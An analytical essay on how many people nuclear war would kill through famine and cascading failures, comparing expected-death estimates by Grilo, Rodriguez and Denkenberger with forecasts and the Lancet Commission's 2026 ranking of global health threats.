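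It is also unclear whether a pulse would cause such a blackout. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes a range of possible effects, starting with minor electrical disturbances. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the American power industry, concluded that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but would probably not bring down the whole national grid. Critics replied that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse.

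There is no good evidence for the 90% figure. A year-long nationwide blackout could still kill millions, because cities hold little food and need electricity to pump water. American grain stores might last 21 months or more, but people can eat the grain only if mills, trains and lorries are working.

### Fertiliser

Roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Xia and colleagues assume that farmers can still get their usual amount. But as Existential Crunch notes, countries hit by nuclear weapons would lose much of their industry, and with it fertiliser and pesticides, so yields would fall further than from the change in climate alone.

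Modelling of the 2026 war with Iran suggests how much a conventional war could reduce food production by disrupting trade. The United States and Israel bombed Iran on 28 February, and within days the fighting had closed the Strait of Hormuz (Blanchet, Barakat and colleagues, 2026, *Iran's humanitarian crisis*). Much of the Gulf's oil, gas and fertiliser passes through the strait. Researchers at two Scottish universities and Scotland's Rural College modelled a severe and lasting disruption. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, they found that farmers would use about 37% less nitrogen fertiliser and that cereal productivity would fall by up to 10%.

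The shortage would cut the harvest by 10%, more than the 7% of crop calories that 5 Tg of soot would destroy. If both happened at once, the harvest would be about 84% of normal (0.93 × 0.90), more than doubling the loss from soot alone. In the years after the largest war when harvests fall to about 10% of normal, the same shortage would lower them to 9%.

### Hunger far from the fighting

Wars can also starve people in distant countries by raising prices. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a team led from Edinburgh modelled the effects on food in 2023. Stopping all Russian and Ukrainian food exports would raise food costs by 2.6%, while higher energy and fertiliser prices would raise them by 74%, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Fertiliser costs could lead to undernourishment for millions*. The team estimated that 61 to 107 million more people could be undernourished and 416,000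 to 1.01 million more could die each year. By comparison, the fighting itself has probably killed several hundred thousand soldiers.

These estimates of deaths assume that fertiliser would stay expensive and people would keep eating the poorer diets, but that mostly did not happen. By May 2025 world prices of wheat and maize had returned to about their early 2020 levels, and fertiliser cost only a little more than it had then.

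Wiggins and colleagues found that staple food prices rose steeply in Mali, Sudan, north-east Nigeria and northern Uganda, peaking in Sudan at 36 to 101 times their early 2020 level. Most of the increase had local causes, mainly failed harvests, but also conflict in Mali and Sudan and a falling currency in Nigeria. World prices played only a minor role. However, Wiggins and colleagues could not measure each cause's share precisely, and expensive fertiliser was one reason for Mali's poor harvests. Some of the deaths that the Edinburgh team feared may therefore well have happened, though nobody has measured how many.

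*International food trade contributes to dietary risks and mortality* estimates that Ukraine's food exports prevent about 12,600 deaths a year in the countries that buy them, mostly by supplying nuts, legumes and vegetables. Those are deaths from unhealthy diets, such as heart disease, so the figure is of little use for estimating deaths from hunger.

For the war with Iran, the Scottish modellers estimate about one million additional diet-related deaths in 2030 and 67 million more people underweight, mostly in poorer regions. Both figures assume that the disruption is severe and sustained. Other forecasts count people who are poor or hungry. Thurlow and Jones (2026), in *Country-level analysis*, use a model from the International Food Policy Research Institute to estimate that about 20 million more people would be in poverty. The World Food Programme found that the war was pushing some people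 into acute hunger (Egypt Independent, *Iran war is pushing millions toward acute hunger, new UN report finds*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) compared the number of people the UN expects the shock to push into chronic hunger by 2030 with the 3.5 million or more who died in the Soviet famine in Ukraine in 1932–33. The article calls the comparison inexact, but that understates the problem, since most chronically hungry people survive.

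Estimates of war deaths still leave out price shocks, which is a serious omission. If the million deaths forecast for 2030 occurred, they could exceed the number killed by weapons in the war. The Ukraine forecast is a reason for caution, because prices fell when farmers and traders adjusted. That adjustment would be much harder after a nuclear war, because harvests would be falling in many countries at once.

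### Cascading failures

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has commissioned papers on effects that researchers have neglected. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) reviewed research on the economic damage and called for an urgent reassessment, because markets, supply chains and digital networks now connect countries much more closely.

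In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026), Nick Ritchie of the University of York describes food, water, energy, trade, finance and government as tightly linked systems built for efficiency, with little spare capacity. Even a limited nuclear war could therefore set off one failure after another. Food prices could soar, and water and power systems could collapse far from any explosion, when people most needed their governments to work. Ritchie wants governments to make these systems more resilient as well as prevent nuclear war.

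Ritchie's argument plausibly explains how even a war that produced little soot could kill people far away. But the paper doesn't estimate deaths, and they are hard to predict from economic damage. In 2010 the ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded more than 100,000 flights and cost airlines $1.7 billion, but nobody starved as a result. Countries can also send help through the links that spread a shock. After floods displaced 6.4 million people in Pakistan in 2022, other countries pledged more than $1.7 billion in aid.

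Disrupting aid is also one of the clearer ways a small nuclear war could kill people elsewhere. The National Academies expect that a single nuclear explosion in a populated area could heavily strain the system that helps displaced people, and that several would be catastrophic for it. Somalis or Sudanese who already rely on that system could lose food and medicine if aid agencies had to send those supplies to the bombed cities.

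### The same person cannot die twice

Adding every neglected cause of death to a famine estimate would count many people more than once. A recent study of skin cancer shows how much difference this can make. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, modelled what happens when soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. They assumed that skin cancer deaths rise or fall in proportion to the dose of ultraviolet light people receive:

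percentage change in deaths = C × percentage change in dose

C is a constant for each type of cancer. If C were 0.6, for example, a 10% higher dose would mean 6% more deaths.

With 5 Tg of soot, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, and skin cancer kills between 21,200 and 75,000 additional people over a century. The two figures come from different climate simulations, and the higher one includes chlorine and bromine from burning cities, which destroy more ozone. Even 75,000 deaths over a century is small compared with the roughly 72,000 people skin cancer already kills every year.

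The war with 150 Tg of soot instead reduces skin cancer deaths by about 17,000 over the century. The soot blocks so much sunlight that ultraviolet light at the ground drops by about 90% within six months. This outweighs a later increase to about 40% above normal by the eighth or ninth year, when much of the soot has gone but the ozone has not recovered.

That calculation assumes that everyone else survives the war. When Xu and colleagues removed the people left without food in Xia's model, the reduction in skin cancer deaths shrank by 94%, from 17,000 to about 1,100, because most of the people counted as avoiding skin cancer would already have starved. About 24% of people would still have food in the version of the famine model that Xu and colleagues used, so the reduction would have been about 4,000 if the famine had hit every country equally. It is smaller because the famine hits hardest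 in northern countries such as Russia and the United States, where the change in skin cancer is also greatest. After the 5 Tg war, removing the people without food makes almost no difference.

The same check works on the famine estimates. For the largest war, Xia and colleagues count 5.34 billion people without food, including people the weapons would kill. Adding the 360 million direct deaths would count those people twice and give 5.70 billion. The remaining food would support 1.36 billion people no matter how many of the others the weapons killed. If weapons kill 360 million of the 6.7 billion people, about 4.98 billion survivors are left without food. Even if all of them died, total deaths would still be 5.34 billion. Excluding the direct deaths also lowers the number without food per direct death from about 15 to 14.

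Subtracting direct deaths avoids counting people twice when the weapons fall on countries that would run out of food anyway. In the United States and Russia, for example, nearly everyone is left without food in the model. In a war between India and Pakistan that produces 16 Tg of soot, the weapons kill 52 million people, but in the model nobody in either country is left without food. The people killed by the weapons and the people left without food don't overlap, so adding the two groups is correct and gives 978 million. Researchers therefore have to check country by country whether to subtract direct deaths.

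Rivers and colleagues' estimates need the same correction. With trade and strict rationing, the researchers estimate that 2.4 billion people would be without food after the largest war. Trade would let survivors anywhere eat the food that the dead no longer need, so subtracting the 360 million direct deaths leaves about 2 billion.

### Which omissions raise the toll

Some omissions matter only after a small war, and one changes direction with the size of the war.

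| Left out of the main famine estimates | Effect on deaths, 5 Tg war | Effect on deaths, 150 Tg war |
|---|---|---|
| Infection and lost medical care among people with food | Raises, possibly by millions a year | Raises, by a small share of the total |
| Lost fertiliser | Raises, possibly by more than the cold does | Raises slightly |
| Power cuts in the countries at war | Raises | Little change, since nearly everyone there is already without food |
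| Higher prices and lost aid in distant countries | Raises | Little change, since the estimate already assumes no trade |
| Skin cancer | Raises by 21,200 to 75,000 over a century | Lowers by about 1,100 over a century |
| Hardier crops and new foods | Lowers | Lowers, possibly by billions |
| Less malaria | Lowers, by under 600,000 a year | Lowers, by under 600,000 a year |
| Migration | Unknown | Unknown |
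| Air pollution | Unknown | Unknown |

Ultraviolet light could do more harm by damaging crops than by causing skin cancer. In one field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, extra ultraviolet light early in the season cut grain yields by 12% to 20%. But nobody knows how crops would respond to extra ultraviolet light in the cold and dim light of a nuclear winter.

Migration, like trade, can help people get food, and it can do so even when food cannot be shipped to them. With 16 Tg of soot, the world would still grow enough for everyone, so open borders could save many of the 926 million people without food. But crowded camps spread disease, and governments might use force to keep people out. After the largest war, few countries would have food to spare.

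War's effect on deaths from air pollution is also hard to judge. Outdoor pollution kills about 4 million people a year, and a war that shut down factories and traffic would remove much of that pollution. But the war would cover whole regions in toxic smoke, and people without gas or electricity would burn wood indoors to keep warm.

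## How many deaths should be expected once the probability of nuclear war is counted?

Researchers calculate expected deaths by multiplying the chance that anyone uses a nuclear weapon, the chance that the first use grows into a large war, and the deaths that such a war would cause. In 2023 Vasco Grilo, who worked as a contractor for ALLFED, did this for famine caused by the cooling after a nuclear war and got 12.9 million expected deaths before 2050. Grilo calculated that an earlier estimate by Luisa Rodriguez implies 630 million, 49 times as many. Their soot estimates are similar, and most of the gap comes from how many people they expect to starve under a given amount of soot.

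### The chance of any nuclear use

The simplest estimate of the probability comes from history. Countries used nuclear weapons in war in one year, 1945, out of the 79 from 1945 to 2023, a base rate of 1.27% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one use in war over the 26 years from 2024 to 2049 is 28%.

A single event gives a very imprecise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for one event in 79 years is 0.03% to 6.9% a year, or about 1% to 84% over 26 years. The 1945 bombings are also a poor guide to the present, because only one country had the bomb then and nobody could strike back. Leaving 1945 out doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then depends on the starting assumption. Treating every yearly probability as equally likely at the start, and then counting 78 years without nuclear use, gives 25% for the next 26 years. Another common starting assumption, which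 puts more weight on very low and very high probabilities, gives 13%.

Forecasters can take more than the base rate into account. On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, the question *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (tetraspace, 2020) covers the period up to 2050. The combined forecast was 32% in August 2023, when Grilo used it. It was 20% in December 2024, when the middle half of forecasters ranged from 11% to 39%, and 25% in November 2025, based on 502 forecasters.

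Individual forecasters can disagree far more than that. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference.

### The chance of a large war

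In Metaculus' *if there is at least one nuclear detonation by 2050* (2021), 46 forecasters gave a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and a 10% chance of more than 1,000, given at least one. Multiplying the 10% by the 25% chance of any use gives a 2.5% chance of a war with more than 1,000 detonations by 2050.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and the median member of the American public 10%.

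The study also gives a rough check on the escalation step. If someone deliberately used a nuclear weapon by 2030, the median expert would raise their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe fourfold and the median superforecaster 6.7-fold. Multiplying their starting estimates by these factors gives about 20% and 7%, both within about a factor of two of the Metaculus figure of 10%. The calculation is crude because the median person on one question may not be the median on the other.

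In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1.8% among superforecasters and 3.4% among experts, though only 12 experts answered. In Grilo's model, the chance of a famine that large is only about 0.4%. The tournament question also counts people killed directly, which explains part of the gap, but these forecasters evidently thought extreme outcomes were more likely than Grilo did.

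In a 2005 survey, 79 nuclear experts gave a median chance of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this is only weak evidence against their forecast, which implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

The risk also changes from year to year. A team of professional forecasters recruited by Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, at 0.35%. If that yearly risk lasted for 26 years, the total chance would be about 9%. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes an 88-hour conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which involved drones, missiles and nuclear threats, and Israeli and American air attacks on Iran that June. The survey by Williams and colleagues came before both.

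New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has lapsed. In Metaculus' *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced* (2021), forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2035 at 4.8% under that condition, though only 25 people had answered.

### Grilo's calculation, step by step

Grilo took most of the inputs from Metaculus and from the soot and crop studies.

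| Step | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one detonation in war before 2050 | 32% | Metaculus |
| Chance that a first detonation leads to a large war | 10.3% | Curve fitted to Metaculus forecasts |
| Chance of a large war before 2050 | 3.3% | 32% × 10.3% |
| Detonations in a large war, on average | 2,090 | Same curve |
| Share of detonations on cities | 21.5% | Metaculus |
| Stratospheric soot per city detonation | 0.0491 Tg | Average of the two rival soot estimates, for 189-kiloton warheads |
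| Soot from a large war | 22.1 Tg | 2,090 × 21.5% × 0.0491 |
| Share of the world's people who starve | 4.43% | Xia and colleagues, adjusted |
| Famine deaths if a large war happens | 392 million | 4.43% of 8.86 billion people |
| Expected famine deaths before 2050 | 12.9 million | 3.3% × 392 million |
| Expected famine deaths per year | 496,000 | 12.9 million ÷ 26 |

A "large war" here means at least 1,070 detonations. Grilo counts no famine deaths from smaller wars, assuming that nobody starves from the cooling until the soot reaches 11.3 Tg. At 0.0491 Tg per detonation on a city, that takes 230 such detonations, or 1,070 in total if 21.5% hit cities.

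The 4.43% comes from the most favourable of Xia and colleagues' no-trade scenarios, in which people eat all the grain now fed to animals and households waste nothing. Grilo then adjusts it as if trade continued, and counts everyone still without food as dead. In their best-known scenario, with no trade and half of the feed grain going to people, 22.1 Tg of soot would leave about 1.2 billion people without food, three times Grilo's figure.

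Grilo's trade adjustment has a flaw. It divides the share of people who are fed by 94.8%, the share that Xia and colleagues estimated could be fed if trade stopped without any soot. That estimate is based on animals eating as they do now, while the rest of Grilo's calculation gives all their grain to people. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, pointed out that the same formula gives a negative number of deaths for 5 Tg of soot. Grilo replied that the formula was meant only for larger amounts.

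### How famine compares with blast in Grilo's estimate

Grilo estimates that a large nuclear war would kill 337 million people directly and that famine would kill 1.16 people for each direct death. That ratio would fall to 0.14 if the Los Alamos team is right about soot, and rise to 9.59 if Toon's group is right.

Grilo's estimate of direct deaths looks much too high. Grilo takes it from Xia and colleagues' table using the war's total explosive power of 395 megatons, but every weapon in that table hits a city, while only about 450 of the 2,090 in Grilo's war do. In the table's 4,400-weapon war, each warhead kills about 82,000 people, so 450 would kill 37 million. Even if that doubles because Grilo's warheads are more powerful, and attacks on military targets add about 25 million, the direct toll would be about 100 million. The famine would then kill about four people for each direct death.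 Rodriguez estimated 30 to 75 million direct deaths in a war between the United States and Russia.

### Where Rodriguez and Denkenberger part from Grilo

In 2019, Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities estimated that a war between the United States and Russia, in which both sides aimed mainly at each other's nuclear forces, would put about 31 Tg of smoke into the atmosphere (90% range 14 to 68 Tg) and cause a famine that killed 5.5 billion people. Grilo reran the model with a larger future population, which raised the average to 6.69 billion deaths. Rodriguez had put the chance of a nuclear war between the two countries at 0.38% a year, or 9.4% before 2050. Multiplying that 9.4% by Grilo's 6.69 billion gives about 630 million expected deaths before 2050.

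| | Grilo | Rodriguez, as Grilo updated it |
|---|---|---|
| Which wars count | At least 1,070 detonations, anywhere | At least one detonation between the United States and Russia |
| Chance before 2050 | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| Soot if the war happens | 22 Tg | About 31 Tg |
| Famine deaths if the war happens | 392 million | 6.69 billion |
| Share of humanity that starves | 4.4% | 76% |
| Expected famine deaths before 2050 | 12.9 million | 630 million |

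Different estimates of the chance of war account for a factor of about 3 in the gap, and different estimates of the famine toll account for a factor of 17. The difference in soot is small.

In 2019, when few studies had linked soot to famine, Rodriguez used a good deal of personal judgement to draw an S-shaped curve through them. One of the studies was IPPNW's count of people at risk of hunger. Xia and colleagues' later crop modelling predicts a much less severe famine. With 31 Tg of soot and no trade, about a quarter of people would be without food, so a death rate of 76% would require a social collapse far beyond the loss of harvests.

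The 630 million is also an overestimate because 9.4% is the chance of at least one detonation, while the death toll is for a war in which Russia and the United States each fire a thousand or more weapons. If only 10.3% of first uses became large wars, as in Grilo's calculation, the 630 million would fall to 65 million. That correction is probably too large, since a nuclear attack by either country on the other is more likely to escalate than a single detonation elsewhere. Rodriguez also accepted the soot studies for the sake of the estimate and warned that the expected harm could be much lower if they were wrong.

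Denkenberger's published 2018 work gives a median estimate of about 30 Tg of soot, so it too is close to Grilo on the physics. They disagree about how people would respond. Denkenberger argued to Grilo that without serious preparation about 25% of humanity could die, because countries might also stop trading fertiliser, fuel, pesticides and machinery, fight further wars or lose control at home. With Grilo's population and probability, a 25% death rate means 2.2 billion deaths if a large war happens and 73 million expected deaths, nearly six times Grilo's figure.

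Some of that gap arises because they count different deaths. Grilo counts only deaths due to the cooling and attributes most of the collapse in trade to wrecked ports, factories and power grids. Denkenberger thinks failed harvests in countries outside the war would themselves cause much of the loss of food trade. The distinction doesn't matter for comparing hunger with weapons, because deaths from the cooling and from wrecked infrastructure are both indirect. So even if every number in Grilo's calculation were right, 12.9 million would be too low an estimate of all expected indirect deaths.

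### Averaging two rival models

Grilo's figure for soot combines two values that differ by a factor of 68. The value inferred from the Los Alamos studies is 0.0000315 Tg per kiloton exploded over a city, and the value inferred from Toon's group is 0.00215 Tg. Grilo took the geometric mean, the square root of their product:

√(0.0000315 × 0.00215) ≈ 0.00026

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 0.00109, about four times as high. Using it would raise Grilo's expected deaths from 12.9 million to 54 million if deaths rise in proportion to soot.

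Calculating expected deaths requires averaging over what might be true. If Toon's group and Los Alamos each have a 50% chance of being right, the expected amount of soot is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean estimates the middle of the range and suits two noisy measurements of one quantity whose errors multiply. Using it here has the same effect as giving Toon's group a weight of 11% and Los Alamos 89%, although Grilo meant to treat them equally.

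The choice of average can make a large difference. In the London forecasts, the arithmetic mean of the highest and lowest answers is 0.01%, a thousand times the geometric mean. Medians also give little weight to high answers. The median in Williams and colleagues' survey is 5%, but a quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, so the mean must be at least 6%.

Grilo avoided higher averages because fitting a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to the two groups' values for soot per kiloton can give an absurdly high mean. If the values mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is 2.28 times their geometric mean. If they mark the 25th and 75th percentiles, it is 16 times the value for Toon's group. This is a good argument against fitting a curve to two points, but not against taking a weighted average of them, which can never exceed the higher value.

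But the value Grilo attributes to Toon's group is too high. It implies that 450 city warheads would produce about 183 Tg of soot, more than the 150 Tg the group expects from 4,400. Grilo calculated it by multiplying one of the group's published totals by 7.5, to allow for more fuel per square metre of city.

The published war scenarios suggest a lower value. Grilo's 450 warheads total about 85 megatons, between a war of 50 megatons with 47 Tg of soot and one of 440 megatons with 150 Tg. Interpolating between the two gives about 56 Tg. With the Los Alamos value, the same warheads would produce 2.7 Tg. The arithmetic mean of 56 and 2.7 is 29 Tg, close to the figures of Rodriguez and Denkenberger and not far above Grilo's 22 Tg, so Grilo's low average and high upper value largely cancel out.

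Grilo's ratios of 0.14 and 9.59 famine deaths per direct death also understate the spread between the two views. Grilo got them by scaling deaths in proportion to soot, which contradicts the assumption that nobody starves below 11.3 Tg. With the Los Alamos value, an average large war falls far short of that threshold, so Grilo's model should give no famine deaths. With the value for Toon's group, about 130 detonations would cross it, and roughly a third of nuclear wars would cause famine instead of a tenth.

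### Rare wars carry most of the expected deaths

In Grilo's model, half of all nuclear wars involve 35 detonations or fewer, but the average is 342 because a few are very large. A war with 35 detonations would put about 0.4 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. All 12.9 million expected famine deaths come from the 3.3% chance of a large war.

Forecasts are least reliable for these extreme cases. In Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050?* (2021), the median answer is about one weapon, but forecasters give a 5.5% chance to more than 50,000, when Grilo expects only about 9,430 to exist. That 5.5% would add at least 2,750 to the expected number of detonations, 25 times Grilo's average, which includes the chance of no war. The same answers imply a 54% chance of at least one detonation, more than double the site's other forecast. Forecasters also give a 9% chance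 to a total yield above 1,000 megatons if there is any detonation. That is almost the same as the 10% they give to more than 1,000 weapons, even though 1,000 megatons would take about 5,300 warheads at 189 kilotons each.

Ordinary uncertainty ranges also hide rare disasters. Grilo's model has a 96.7% chance of negligible famine deaths before 2050, so a 90% range would run from roughly zero to roughly zero and leave out every scenario with substantial famine deaths. Grilo instead gives 803 million deaths as the 95th percentile, a level with only a 5% chance of being exceeded. This can't be right, and Grilo seems to have applied the spread of death tolls in large nuclear wars to the 32% chance of any nuclear detonation.

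### When multiplying averages goes wrong

Grilo multiplied single average values, while Rodriguez and Denkenberger ran simulations that drew each input from a range. Multiplying averages gives the right expected value only if the inputs vary independently and the result changes in proportion to each of them, and probably neither is true of nuclear war.

In wars with more detonations, a larger share are likely to hit cities, because governments that have lost control of a war have less reason to spare cities. Suppose half of large wars have 1,000 detonations with 5% on cities, and the other half have 3,180 with 38% on cities. The averages then match Grilo's 2,090 detonations and 21.5% on cities. Multiplying those two averages gives about 450 city detonations, but the average number across these wars is about 630, or 40% more.

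Famine deaths also don't rise in proportion to soot. If a war had an equal chance of producing no soot or 22.1 Tg, the average would be about 11 Tg, just below Grilo's threshold, and a calculation using that average would give no famine deaths. The expected toll would be half of the 392 million deaths at 22.1 Tg, or 196 million. When most people are already without food, extra soot adds fewer deaths, so using averages can overstate the toll.

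The range would also be wider if the sources of uncertainty were correlated. Grilo treated four sources as independent and found that the 95th-percentile death rate after a large war was 702 times the 5th-percentile rate. If all four moved together, the ratio would be about 110,000.

### Grilo's second thoughts

After publishing, Grilo noticed Xia and colleagues' result that a world sharing its food equally could feed everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. Grilo's original calculation made the same assumptions about trade, animal feed and waste but had famine starting at 10.5 Tg, before a small correction for how long soot stays up. It differed only in assuming unequal sharing, which Grilo thought could hardly explain such a large gap. The estimate of 392 million might therefore be far too high.

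That inference is too optimistic. Unequal sharing can kill a great many people during a small shortage, as Sen argues it did in Bengal, and it would probably do more harm after a nuclear war.

Grilo also realised that the geometric mean estimates a median when the calculation needs a mean, and thought that correcting this would roughly double the estimated deaths. Grilo guessed that, with both changes, the best estimate had a 50% chance of falling between a third and three times the original. Grilo later defended the geometric mean, withdrew that guess and wrote that the original might be too low overall. The reason is unclear, since the only remaining correction would lower it.

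### Expected deaths with newer forecasts

Replacing Grilo's 32% chance of any nuclear use with the November 2025 forecast of 25% lowers the chance of a large war from 3.3% to 2.6%. The table combines that figure and the two medians from Williams and colleagues with the three famine tolls.

| Chance of a large war | If it kills 392 million by famine (Grilo) | If it kills 2.2 billion (Denkenberger's 25%) | If it kills 6.69 billion (Rodriguez) |
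|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (superforecasters, by 2045) | 4 million | 22 million | 67 million |
| 2.6% (Metaculus, by 2050) | 10 million | 57 million | 172 million |
| 5% (experts, by 2045) | 20 million | 111 million | 335 million |

Expected famine deaths range from 4 million to 335 million. The choice of famine toll changes the result by a factor of 17, and the choice of probability by a factor of 5. The first and last rows are somewhat too high, because Williams and colleagues asked about any nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths, which includes wars too small to fit Grilo's definition.

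The most believable values are in the middle row, between 10 and 57 million. Rodriguez's toll is far above what the crop models support, and Grilo's toll leaves out deaths from wrecked infrastructure. But if the Los Alamos team is right about soot, cooling would add almost nothing to the toll, and the remaining famine deaths would come from broken trade and lost supplies.

Weighting by probability also narrows the gap between famine deaths and direct deaths, because in these models small nuclear wars kill people directly without causing a famine. If a large war killed 100 million people directly, its 2.6% probability would give 2.6 million expected direct deaths, about a quarter of the 10 million expected from famine. Smaller wars make up the other 22.4 percentage points of the 25% chance of nuclear use. If they killed 5 million people each on average, they would add 1.1 million expected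 direct deaths, and expected famine deaths would be 2.7 times expected direct deaths instead of 3.9 times.

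## How do war, famine and pandemics compare on one scale?

The most believable estimates of expected famine deaths from nuclear war range from 10 to 57 million before 2050, or 0.4 to 2.2 million a year. A long-run average for pandemics is about 2.5 million deaths a year, and one forecast for conventional wars comes to about 1.1 million. These figures are close enough that their ranking can change depending on the unit, how probability is treated, or whether a wartime famine counts as war or famine.

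### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, announced in 2022, published the most ambitious attempt at a common scale in October 2026. Its chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The Commission examined hundreds of possible threats and kept 17, each of which could cause the loss of more than a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) between 2025 and 2100. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson 2026) reports that COVID-19 caused the loss of about 500 million.

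The Commission puts malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict, including the famine that would follow it, in a separate group because they could cause human extinction, which it defines as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Natural pandemics and conventional war are in a second group of 15, alongside smoking, air pollution and high blood pressure. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely this century. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which Murray considered too early to include, according to CSIS's interview summary, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*.

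For each threat, the Commission estimated the health loss that policy could still prevent. The figures below come from Europa Press's *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) and Dockrill's *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026).

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
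| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict and famine | 9.35 |
| Natural pandemics | Between 1 and 13.8 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

The range for pandemics is inferred. Every threat in the second group exceeds 1 billion, and only obesity, education and inequality are at the top of that group. The Commission also estimates 133 million avoidable deaths from nuclear conflict.

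The world lost 2.8 billion DALYs to all diseases and injuries in 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), by the Global Burden of Disease collaborators. The avoidable loss from nuclear conflict over 76 years therefore equals a little over three years of global disease and injury at the 2023 rate.

### Is the avoidable loss an expected value?

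The World Health Summit's launch notice, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, describes the measure both as "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs and as the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario. These are different quantities, because the difference between two scenarios does not depend on how likely each one is.

Two invented threats show why this matters. All losses are in billions of DALYs.

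| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the best course | 2 | 5 |
| Loss on the worst course | 12 | 10 |
| Gap between the two | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of the worst course if policy stays the same | 10% | 50% |
| Expected loss | 3 | 7.5 |
| Expected loss that the best course would avoid | 1 | 2.5 |

Threat A has twice the gap, but taking the best course would save more health from threat B.

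The Commission's figure for climate change compares warming of 1.8 °C with warming of 4.4 °C, but in 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C. If losses rose in proportion to warming, moving from 2.8 to 1.8 °C would avoid about 0.7 billion DALYs, which is below the Commission's own threshold, instead of 1.89 billion. The figure also leaves out drought, displacement and effects on mental health, and including them would raise it.

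The Commission treats nuclear conflict differently. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes it as saying that the outcomes range from no deaths to extinction. The unweighted difference between those two would be around 9 billion deaths. The published figure of 133 million is about 1.5% of that, so the Commission must have weighted by probability, as Europa Press reports. The figure is best read as the difference in expected deaths between a world that works hard to prevent nuclear war and one that does badly at it. It is not the expected toll on the present course or a forecast of how many people a war would kill.

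The table above mixes two kinds of number. The losses for nuclear conflict and AI are already discounted for probability. Obesity is certain to occur, but its figure is a gap between possible courses and leaves out the chance of the worst one. Obesity may well cause a greater loss of health than nuclear war over this century, but the Commission's ratio of about 2.5 to 1 is weak evidence of how much greater.

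### Whose probabilities?

There is no historical record of human extinction, so the Commission took its odds partly from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made predictions alone, then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. Months of argument did little to close the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

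The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons, about 2% from AI, 1% from a natural pathogen and 0.8% from an engineered pathogen. Experts in the relevant fields gave 8% for nuclear weapons and 12% for AI.

With a population of 9 billion, a catastrophe would kill at least 900 million people. The superforecasters' odds therefore imply at least 36 million expected deaths from nuclear catastrophes by 2100 and at least 16 million from the two kinds of pathogen together. The experts' nuclear odds imply at least 72 million. These figures are minimums, so the Commission's 133 million is compatible with all of them.

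Nuclear war ranks above pandemics here partly because the tournament counted only events that kill more than 10% of humanity as catastrophes. COVID-19 killed about 0.3%, and the 1918 influenza killed just under 3% if its toll was 50 million. The threshold leaves out every pandemic of the past century, and with them a large part of the expected toll.

Of the Commission's figures, the one for AI is the most sensitive to the odds of extinction. The Commission's 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths from nuclear conflict work out to about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, the extinction of 9 billion people would mean 630 billion DALYs. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction by AI would then give 2.5 billion expected DALYs, and the experts' 3% would give 19 billion. The Commission's 10.4 billion lies between them. Anderson notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the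 AI company Anthropic, recently gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. That would give over 60 billion, far more than the figure for obesity.

The same check gives a different result for nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074% and experts put it at 0.55%, which would give 0.5 billion and 3.5 billion DALYs. Most of the Commission's 9.35 billion therefore probably comes from wars that humanity survives, and depends on the famine estimates.

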